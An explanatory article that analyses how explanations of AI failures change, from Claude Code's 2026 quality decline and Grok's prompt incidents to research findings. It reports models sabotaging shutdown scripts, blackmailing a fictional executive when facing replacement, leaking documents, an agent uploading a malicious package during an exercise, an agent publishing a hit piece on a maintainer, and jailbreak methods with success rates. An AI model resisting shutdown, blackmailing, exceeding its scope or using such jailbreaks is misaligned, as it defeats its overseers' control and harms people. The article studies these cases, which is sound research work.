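Users may not be getting answers from the model they selected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safety filters flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's apps sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only a separate log entry recorded the switch, so evaluators who didn't search the logs could blame Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's mistakes.

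### The decline of Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March 2026 users began complaining that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. The most detailed complaint came on April 2 from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to VentureBeat, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She estimated that the model's reasoning had become much shallower since February and found that the agent now tended to edit files before reading enough of them.

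Many users believed Anthropic had secretly weakened the model to save computing power. They had some reason to suspect this, because on March 26 the company had tightened usage limits at busy times "to manage growing demand". Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also reported a more innocent theory, that people had grown used to Claude and were noticing flaws they had overlooked before.

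Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the accusation that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model was false. He said Anthropic had lowered the default "effort", which controls how much the model reasons, because users had complained that the model used too many tokens. He also thought Laurenzo had misread her logs, because a February update had hidden the model's reasoning without shortening it. His colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote on April 11 that Anthropic does not degrade its models to cope with demand and had found no evidence for the strongest claims.

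Some of the public evidence was poor. On April 12 the operators of a benchmark called BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that the model had been weakened. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first test had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the 6 tasks included in both tests, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

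Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model.

| Change | In effect | Where the fault lay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | A harness setting | Less reasoning before each answer |
| Old reasoning cleared repeatedly after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug in the harness | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
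| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | The system prompt | Worse code, with a 3% drop in one evaluation |

The first two changes overlapped for nearly two weeks, and the third began after Anthropic had fixed both. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The second change, the caching bug, also used up people's allowances faster, because clearing the reasoning forced Claude Code to reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored. Anthropic released this bug on the same day it tightened the limits at busy times, so a user whose allowance suddenly ran out faster could have been affected by either or both.

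When two faults overlap, fixing one may help so little that the fault seems harmless. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that he had set the effort to maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). This rough ablation suggested that the lower default was not the whole explanation. But the lower default could still have done harm, because the caching bug, which raising the effort would not have fixed, may also have been affecting his sessions.

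Cherny's explanation was confirmed for many of the complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent in the first three weeks of March, but the forgetfulness that began on March 26 was traced to the caching bug instead. Anthropic was slow to say so publicly. On April 16, Axios reported that the company had answered its questions by pointing to a March 6 post about the effort setting. Anthropic had already fixed the caching bug by the time the article appeared.

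The postmortem also leaves some reported declines unexplained. The decline in reasoning that Laurenzo measured began in February, before any of the three changes. Hidden reasoning might explain her measurement, as Cherny argued, or the cause might be a setting introduced on February 9 that let the model decide how much to reason. Cherny had mentioned this setting, but the postmortem does not. None of the three faults was active in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code at the time of the BridgeBench retest, so any real drop in that test would have needed another cause.

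InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds two complaints from Reddit. Some users objected that Claude Code was handing subtasks to Haiku, a smaller model, more often than they expected. Another user found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal, and counteracted them with a script that ran before each edit. InfoQ took the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but extra checks might improve the code with or without a length limit.

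Some people also still believed the theory of a computing shortage, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Anthropic told her that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the decline had specific technical causes, and both could be true. Reducing reasoning saves computing power whatever the motive, so the list of changes doesn't show why the company made them. The more serious accusation, that Anthropic was serving a weaker model, conflicts with the postmortem, in which the company said the API and the serving software were unaffected.

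### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither staff use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The caching bug was especially hard to find. After a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to make the session quicker and cheaper to resume. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

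Testing in a new session would never have triggered the bug. Testing in an idle session might also have missed it, because a separate change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. An internal experiment with message queues further complicated the search. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

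Idle sessions were normal for some customers, although Anthropic described them as a corner case. Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

The length limit went undetected for another reason. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response unless the task required more, and several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not publish how many evaluations it ran, and a single drop among many could be chance, though this is less likely because it appeared in both models.

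A drop of this size is hard to see in a small test. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. With 50 results, the success rate must change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with 2.3 points for 1,400 results. The tracker would need about four weeks to collect 1,400 results, but the length limit lasted only four days.

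### How many reruns a rare failure needs

An engineer who receives a complaint usually tries to reproduce the failure. If the attempt fails, the engineer may conclude that the user was mistaken or that the model's behavior just varies unpredictably. Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on how often the failure occurs.

If a failure has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

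(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the failure occurs once in 1,000 runs and the engineer tries 200 times, the chance of never seeing it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The engineer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that 200 reruns miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost zero | 29 |
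| 1 in 100 | 13% | 299 |
| 1 in 400 | 61% | 1,197 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 2,995 |

The Codex bug that mixed languages affected fewer than 1 in 400 sessions, so a team that tried a few hundred at random would probably have missed it.

Knowing what triggers a failure can eliminate most of the testing needed to find it. Suppose a bug spoils one in ten sessions that have been idle for an hour, and only one in 100 test sessions has been idle that long. The bug then appears in one test session in 1,000, so random testing needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who knows to wait an hour needs only 29. If no test session sits idle for an hour, testing will not reveal the bug at all. Users' descriptions of what they were doing are therefore very valuable. Anthropic credited people who had posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults.

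The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If a failure used to occur once in 1,000 runs, 200 clean runs are weak evidence that the repair worked, because the old software would have produced as many most of the time.

### Investigations that found some of the faults

OpenAI's investigation of Codex in October 2025 began with complaints similar to those about Claude Code. The team moved all OpenAI staff to the version customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off). It then tested possible causes one by one. According to Tibo, it found several small causes rather than one large one. For example, some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and quality fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more.

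Users had also complained that tasks took too long. The team saw no general slowdown, but noticed that the model sometimes retried a task with longer and longer time limits. The team attributed this to the model, which OpenAI had designed to be persistent.

Software caused at least some of the slow tasks. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a fault he reported as an outside developer in January 2026. A security feature released on October 1 was removing settings that some programs use to find fast mathematical libraries or a graphics processor. The programs still worked, but they used slower methods. In one of Fitch's tests, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. The usual diagnostic tools could not detect the security code because it ran before they started. OpenAI merged a fix the day after Fitch reported the fault.

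Fitch's discovery adds to OpenAI's account but does not overturn it. The fault affected only certain set-ups, and users had begun complaining around the launch of a new model in mid-September, before the faulty release. Nobody has shown how many of the slow tasks the fault explains.

Anthropic also had to extend an earlier explanation. Its incident report *Model output quality* (2025) stated on September 9 that the company had found and resolved two bugs behind a decline in Claude's answers. Anthropic kept investigating, and three days later it added another model to those affected by the second bug. Its postmortem of September 17 covered three faults. The first two bugs were real, but fixing them did not prove that Anthropic had found every fault.

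### Grok's changed instructions

In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, twice caused a scandal that the company attributed to changed instructions. On May 14 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. According to Gizmodo, xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

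An altered prompt fits the evidence well, because Grok's behaviour changed suddenly and on one subject. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. When Grok then questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, xAI did not at first say whether the same modification was responsible.

The explanations changed more in July. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time, it called the posts an error "from an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact. The next day Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025).

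xAI later gave a different cause, which it called "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement reproduced by Wccftech. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other software at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 added obsolete instructions to Grok's prompt, where they remained for 16 hours. One instruction, quoted by eWeek, told Grok not to be afraid "to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of users' posts.

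xAI's account reverses Grok's own explanation, because xAI traced the posts to new instructions rather than an earlier model. Musk's explanation is harder to grade. An instruction to match users' tone would make a chatbot more compliant, so he may have described the behaviour correctly, and xAI's account would then deepen his. But he did not mention any instructions, and his remark could easily be read as blaming manipulative users or the model's own tendency to comply. If he meant that, xAI's account reverses his explanation too.

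The word "independent" is also too strong if xAI meant that the choice of model made no difference. The instructions may have triggered the posts, but another model might have followed them without praising Hitler. Giving the same instructions to several models would show how much Grok's training contributed.

Days later, Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler", a name from the July 8 posts, but for a different reason. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about the earlier incident. Someone who recognised the name might have wrongly assumed that the obsolete instructions were back and looked for the fault there.

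### Testing for changes from outside

Users who suspect that a model has changed can test it repeatedly, but a badly chosen test can mislead them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. It initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy on 500 prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

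AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that every number in the original test was prime. Its own test used 500 composite (non-prime) numbers without small factors. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime, and the March version had scored almost perfectly on the original test because it habitually answered "prime".

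Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers, many of them easier. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, partly because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. Its behaviour had therefore changed, but the original result greatly exaggerated its loss of ability.

Newer methods can detect much smaller changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that shifts in these probabilities can reveal even a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, disclosed the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that uses only the first token of each answer. A detected change doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse,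 and something as simple as a new system prompt can cause one.

Comparing two routes to the same model helps locate a fault. In the spring of 2026, a developer could have given the same tasks to Opus 4.6 through Claude Code and through Anthropic's API, using the same effort setting. Worse results in Claude Code than through the API would have suggested a fault in Claude Code's harness or system prompt. But to catch the caching bug, the developer would also have had to leave the session idle for an hour.

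## Motives read into model behaviour

Even when the software around a model works as intended, investigators can't tell why the model did something alarming from the act alone. An AI agent that disables a shutdown script may have had conflicting instructions, or may have been continuing a familiar kind of story from its training text. Training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks whatever stood in the way, or a person may have told it to disable the script. Early reports often describe such an agent as defending its life, since that is how the act looks.

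These explanations call for different repairs. They also make different predictions, so researchers can test them by changing one condition and rerunning the model.

| Explanation | A change that tests it | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model values its own survival | Request the shutdown after the task is finished | The model still resists |
| The instructions conflict | State which instruction comes first | Resistance stops |
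| The model repeats a pattern from text | Add training stories about well-behaved AI | Resistance becomes rarer |
| Training rewarded finishing at any cost | Retrain without that reward | Resistance becomes rarer |
| A person directed the act | Run the agent with nobody able to message it | The behaviour stops |

Several explanations of a model's behaviour can be true at once, because they describe causes at different levels. For example, a habit from training may appear only when the instructions allow it. Some experiments also can't distinguish between possible explanations. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested a pattern learned from human data, an aversion to harming other agents, or "AI solidarity". The behaviour became more common when a model knew that another model existed,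 which would follow from any of the three explanations.

### The shutdown experiments

The best-tested dispute of this kind began in 2025, when Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, announced experiments that it wrote up in full that July. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of easy maths problems on a virtual computer. Partway through, the models received a notice that the computer would shut down. They could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

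In those runs, o3 had no instruction to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 and two other OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Critics objected that the models' instructions still conflicted, since they couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. The researchers then tried four clearer wordings, from the mildest, which was to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", to the strongest, which gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests after being told to allow it with the task incomplete.

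Other changes to the prompt gave mixed evidence of a survival motive. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. A warning that the model would "never run again" increased it substantially in every model tested. Schlatter and colleagues thought the models probably recognised the dramatic warning as fiction, in which case they may have been playing a character who fights for its life rather than acting on a survival motive of their own. Moving the instruction to the system prompt made resistance more common, even though OpenAI trains its models to prioritise the system prompt. The researchers could not explain this result and did not claim to know the models' motive.

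*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, attributes the model's behaviour to ambiguous instructions. The team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
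| The same, with notice that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures because the team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A run counted as non-compliant if the model first saved its work or submitted its answers early, although neither is sabotage.

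In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and 89% of those with one, Gemini considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, which may explain why it hesitated. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume the announcement is another puzzle.

The perfect score under clearer instructions is weaker evidence than it seems, because an instruction can suppress a tendency that had another cause, as OpenAI's revised system prompt did with ChatGPT's flattery. The new wording also made two changes at once. It told the model which order came first, and it told the model to keep requesting problems. The version with the late shutdown is more informative because it removed the conflict without changing the original instructions. A model that valued survival for its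 own sake would have had as much reason to resist after finishing. Gemini never resisted, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in 500 runs each. A mild preference for survival could still exist, as the DeepMind team acknowledges, and the models may not have believed the threat.

In the comments on the write-up, a critic argued that this misses the danger. Almost any task is harder for a model to complete once it has been switched off, so a capable model could work out a reason to resist each time it receives a task, even without a lasting wish to survive. A DeepMind researcher replied that if the goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also set limits that override it. Both accept that the models in this test resisted in order to finish their tasks, but they disagree about whether written limits will keep working as models improve.

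Palisade answered with a larger study in September 2025. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sabotaged shutdowns under the strictest wording, and that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that models resisted even when only their computer was to be turned off. Palisade concluded that survival and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". It thought the likeliest cause was reinforcement learning that had taught some models to put finishing tasks above following instructions, but the Live Science headline still led with a possible "survival drive".

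The DeepMind team had tried Palisade's clearer prompts and found that they worked less well than its own. So two sets of instructions that a person would call unambiguous can have different effects. A commenter on Palisade's July post got a similar result working from a different theory, that reasoning models behave as if an unseen grader will score them. The commenter rewrote the task so that accepting the shutdown earned the points. In 100 runs each, o3 never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. Adding the "never run again" warning did not bring the behaviour back in o3.

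That result fits Palisade's theory about training, but it also fits the ambiguity theory, because the rewritten prompt was clearer. To separate the two, a developer would have to train a model without the suspected reward and repeat the test. For now, survival is no longer the leading explanation. Unclear instructions contributed to the behaviour of Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, but they explain Grok 4's behaviour poorly. The best candidate for Grok 4 is a habit from training, though this is still untested.

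### How many runs an ablation needs

A change in wording tests a motive only if the difference it makes is larger than chance would produce. If a model misbehaves at rate *p*₁ in *n*₁ runs of the original version and at rate *p*₂ in *n*₂ runs of the altered one, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Suppose a model sabotages its shutdown in 20 of 100 runs, and in 12 of 100 after researchers remove a line about its survival. The 95% confidence interval for this 8-point drop runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the line may have had no effect or even slightly reduced sabotage. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval is about 5 to 11 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 12%, researchers need about 330 runs of each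 version.

The shutdown dispute includes comparisons of both sizes. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week replication in which o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in 15% of 100 runs. Palisade's rate for the same model and condition was 23.4% of 1,000 runs. The replication's author considered the gap unsurprising with so few runs. But by the formula above, the gap is 8 points with an interval of about 1 to 16, so a small difference in set-up may also have contributed.

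| Comparison | Runs of each version | Fall in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, 20% to 12% | 100 | 8 | −2 to 18 |
| Invented example, 20% to 12% | 1,000 | 8 | 5 to 11 |
| o4-mini with DeepMind-style wording, 15% to 0% (BlueDot) | 100 | 15 | 8 to 22 |
| Gemini with precedence stated, 16% to 0% (DeepMind) | 1,000 | 16 | 14 to 18 |

As with rare software faults, clean runs don't prove that the rate is zero. A hundred clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Even the lower rate could matter for an agent that people run millions of times.

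The interval accounts only for chance. It doesn't show which part of a rewritten prompt made the difference, and it makes the result look better than it is when someone has tried many wordings and reports the best. The commenter who rewrote Palisade's task had adjusted the prompt using o4-mini and codex-mini, and warned readers to discount the results for those two models. The o3 result is better evidence because the commenter didn't use o3 when adjusting the prompt.

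### Blackmail and its origins in training

The blackmail finding first appeared in May 2025 in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Decoder's report on the tests, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, described the model as sometimes showing "a mind of its own".

A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gave the details. The model played an email agent at a fictional company, instructed to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and would replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. The testers had removed gentler options, for example by making the executive's superiors unreachable. They had also revised the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

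Anthropic then removed the conflict of goals. The model now had no assigned goal, and its replacement would share the company's priorities.

| Model | Blackmail with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail with threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. The table is evidence against a single motive for all the models. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 behaved similarly in the full scenario, but GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing completely when the conflict was removed, while Opus 4 hardly changed. In a separate test of corporate espionage, all 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time when their goals conflicted with the company's, even though the emails included a guarantee that nobody would replace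 them. This shows that self-preservation is not necessary for this kind of misconduct.

Anthropic concluded that the blackmail came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". Its evidence was the models' chain of thought, which often described blackmail as unethical and then recommended it. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, so a missing rule can't have been the whole explanation.

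It is harder to rule out that the models were continuing a story. Anthropic acknowledged that putting the affair so close to the shutdown notice might have prompted the models to use it as a plot device. It asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the scenario was a test. In 500 runs, the model blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it had written that the situation was real and 6.5% when it had written that it was being evaluated. This suggests that the behaviour was not merely a performance for testers. However, the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, and the experiment did not control what it believed, so this is only a correlation. A model continuing a thriller might also have its character declare that the danger is real.

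Anthropic published its explanation of the blackmail in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible origins. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded blackmail by accident, or other training, such as training for capabilities, might have caused it as a side effect. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. The researchers now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses. In the shorter *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic says that accidental rewards were one of its two main early hypotheses and that it has dropped that one.

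Several experiments support the new account. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misconduct, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Training on a larger mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When Anthropic put a smaller model through a reduced version of its later training, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if that training had been rewarding blackmail.

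But the reduced version focused on alignment data, and the longer reinforcement learning experiments used tasks aimed at harmlessness. Neither would reveal a bad habit that came from training on, say, difficult coding tasks. Anthropic therefore has good evidence that its safety training didn't accidentally reward the behaviour, but much less evidence that the behaviour wasn't a side effect of other training.

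The role of fiction is also less certain than some of the coverage implies. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* mentions the stories in its headline, though the article also reports that later training failed to suppress the behaviour. Good stories can improve a model whether or not bad ones caused the bad behaviour. A direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one without fiction about dangerous AI.

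Other results in the paper bear more on how to fix the misconduct than on what caused it. Training on examples in which the model declined to misbehave lowered misconduct from 22% to 15%, while examples that also discussed its values and ethics lowered it to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had broader training.

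The 2026 account keeps threats and conflicting goals as triggers, as in the June 2025 account, and adds a plausible reason why the model was susceptible. The phrase "deliberate strategic reasoning" now seems less apt. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Such a story would contain a scheming character's strategic reasoning, so the reasoning text can't show which description is right.

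### A belief tested by editing the transcript

Anthropic had to withdraw a more recent explanation of what Claude had believed. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts had described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up left the models connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic initially said Claude appeared to have believed its targets were part of the simulation, because Claude had regularly written this in its chain of thought.

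For a later assessment, Anthropic used ablation to test whether the model's belief that it was in a simulation was driving the attack. Researchers cut the transcript shortly before a decision, edited the evidence the model saw and let it continue. If the belief was driving the attack, signs that the system was real should have made the model hold back. When researchers added such signs just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It continued to act against outside systems in about 45% of runs with or without them.

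Strong hints that the host was live on the public internet did not stop the upload by the original route. Only an explicit statement did, and in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated alternative. The researchers also inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three more turns of its own activity followed. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

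The company now writes that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It attributes the attacks to recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence, though it found no single root cause in training. The faulty set-up blamed in July was real and necessary for the attacks, but it no longer looks like the main problem. The edits left most of the earlier transcript in place, so the model may have been continuing misconduct that was already there. Still, this is a better test than METR could run of the disputed motive in the Hugging Face break-in, because METR had no access to the main model.

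### People behind apparently autonomous agents

These tests all assume that the model chose the act, which was often doubtful on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Evidence of human involvement soon followed, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarises much of it. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were running the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media reported that an exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist, so those screenshots were not evidence of spontaneous machine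 behaviour.

Li tried to measure human influence across the site from the timing of posts. The agents' software normally wakes them at fixed intervals of four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li took a result below 0.5 to mean regular, probably autonomous posting, and a result above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group and the rest in between. Li also examined six viral phenomena and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent.

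Timing is an indirect measure of human influence. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time would score about 0.7, in the ambiguous range, even if nobody prompted it. A single long gap can raise the score further, so an agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, which is how long the site was shut down in early February, would score about 1.4 and count as human-influenced unless the analyst excluded the long gap.

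Li's main check was the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that returned in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular posters tended to have attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts. Promotional wording and other signs in the text also did not match the timing groups. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that Moltbook demonstrated independent machine culture, but it does not establish who wrote most of the posts.

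In the same weeks, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it, and the agent published an article attacking him. On February 12, Willison (2026) described the agent as autonomous enough to have responded to the rejection with the article. The agent's anonymous operator then came forward and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

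The operator denied ordering or reviewing the article, but had told the agent to blog frequently and to answer comments without asking first. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Some lines contain spelling mistakes typical of a person, but the agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when certain lines had appeared.

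Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His evidence for autonomy is 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them. But the operator is anonymous, and there are no logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

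If the operator's account is true, the early description of an autonomous attack omitted that a person had supplied at least some of the combative instructions and then left the agent unsupervised. Researchers could test part of this without the operator's cooperation. They could reject an agent's code many times in a private copy of the project, using the published personality file in half of the runs and the software's default file in the other half. If the attacks came almost entirely from the runs with the published file, the file would be a cause, whoever wrote it. The test could not show whether the operator also sent the agent a message that day.

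## Changing explanations of why jailbreaks work

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In these cases a person clearly wanted the result, so the question is why the model complied. Researchers have revised their explanations several times since 2023, usually after experiments on models that anyone can download.

Explaining one attack is different from explaining the weakness behind many. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous question in English but answers it in a rarer language. A lack of safety training in that language might fully explain this attack, but it would not explain why role-play also works. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), which favours explaining attacks one at a time, argues that different jailbreaks may strengthen or suppress different concepts inside a model.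 If so, a theory that is right about jailbreaks in general can still be wrong about a particular one.

### Competing objectives and narrow safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. One, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attack can set the first two aims against the third. The other, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gives a model its skills, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

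Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by trying 30 attack methods on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The table shows the share of requests that the models answered.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play attack | 75% | 0% |
| Steering the opening words of the reply | 22% | 0% |
| Ruling out the usual phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
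| Encoding the request | 34% | 38% |
| The previous three combined | 56% | 66% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The researchers also ran altered versions of some attacks as controls. When they reversed the rules against refusal phrases, GPT-4 went from answering 8 of the 32 requests to answering none, which is good evidence that the rules mattered. Replacing the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting reduced the number from 7 to 2, but with so few requests, that difference could be due to chance.

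The best evidence for mismatched generalisation came from comparing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand encoded requests, whereas GPT-4 understood them and answered about a third, so the vulnerability had appeared along with the ability to decode them. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself and might add new ways to attack them.

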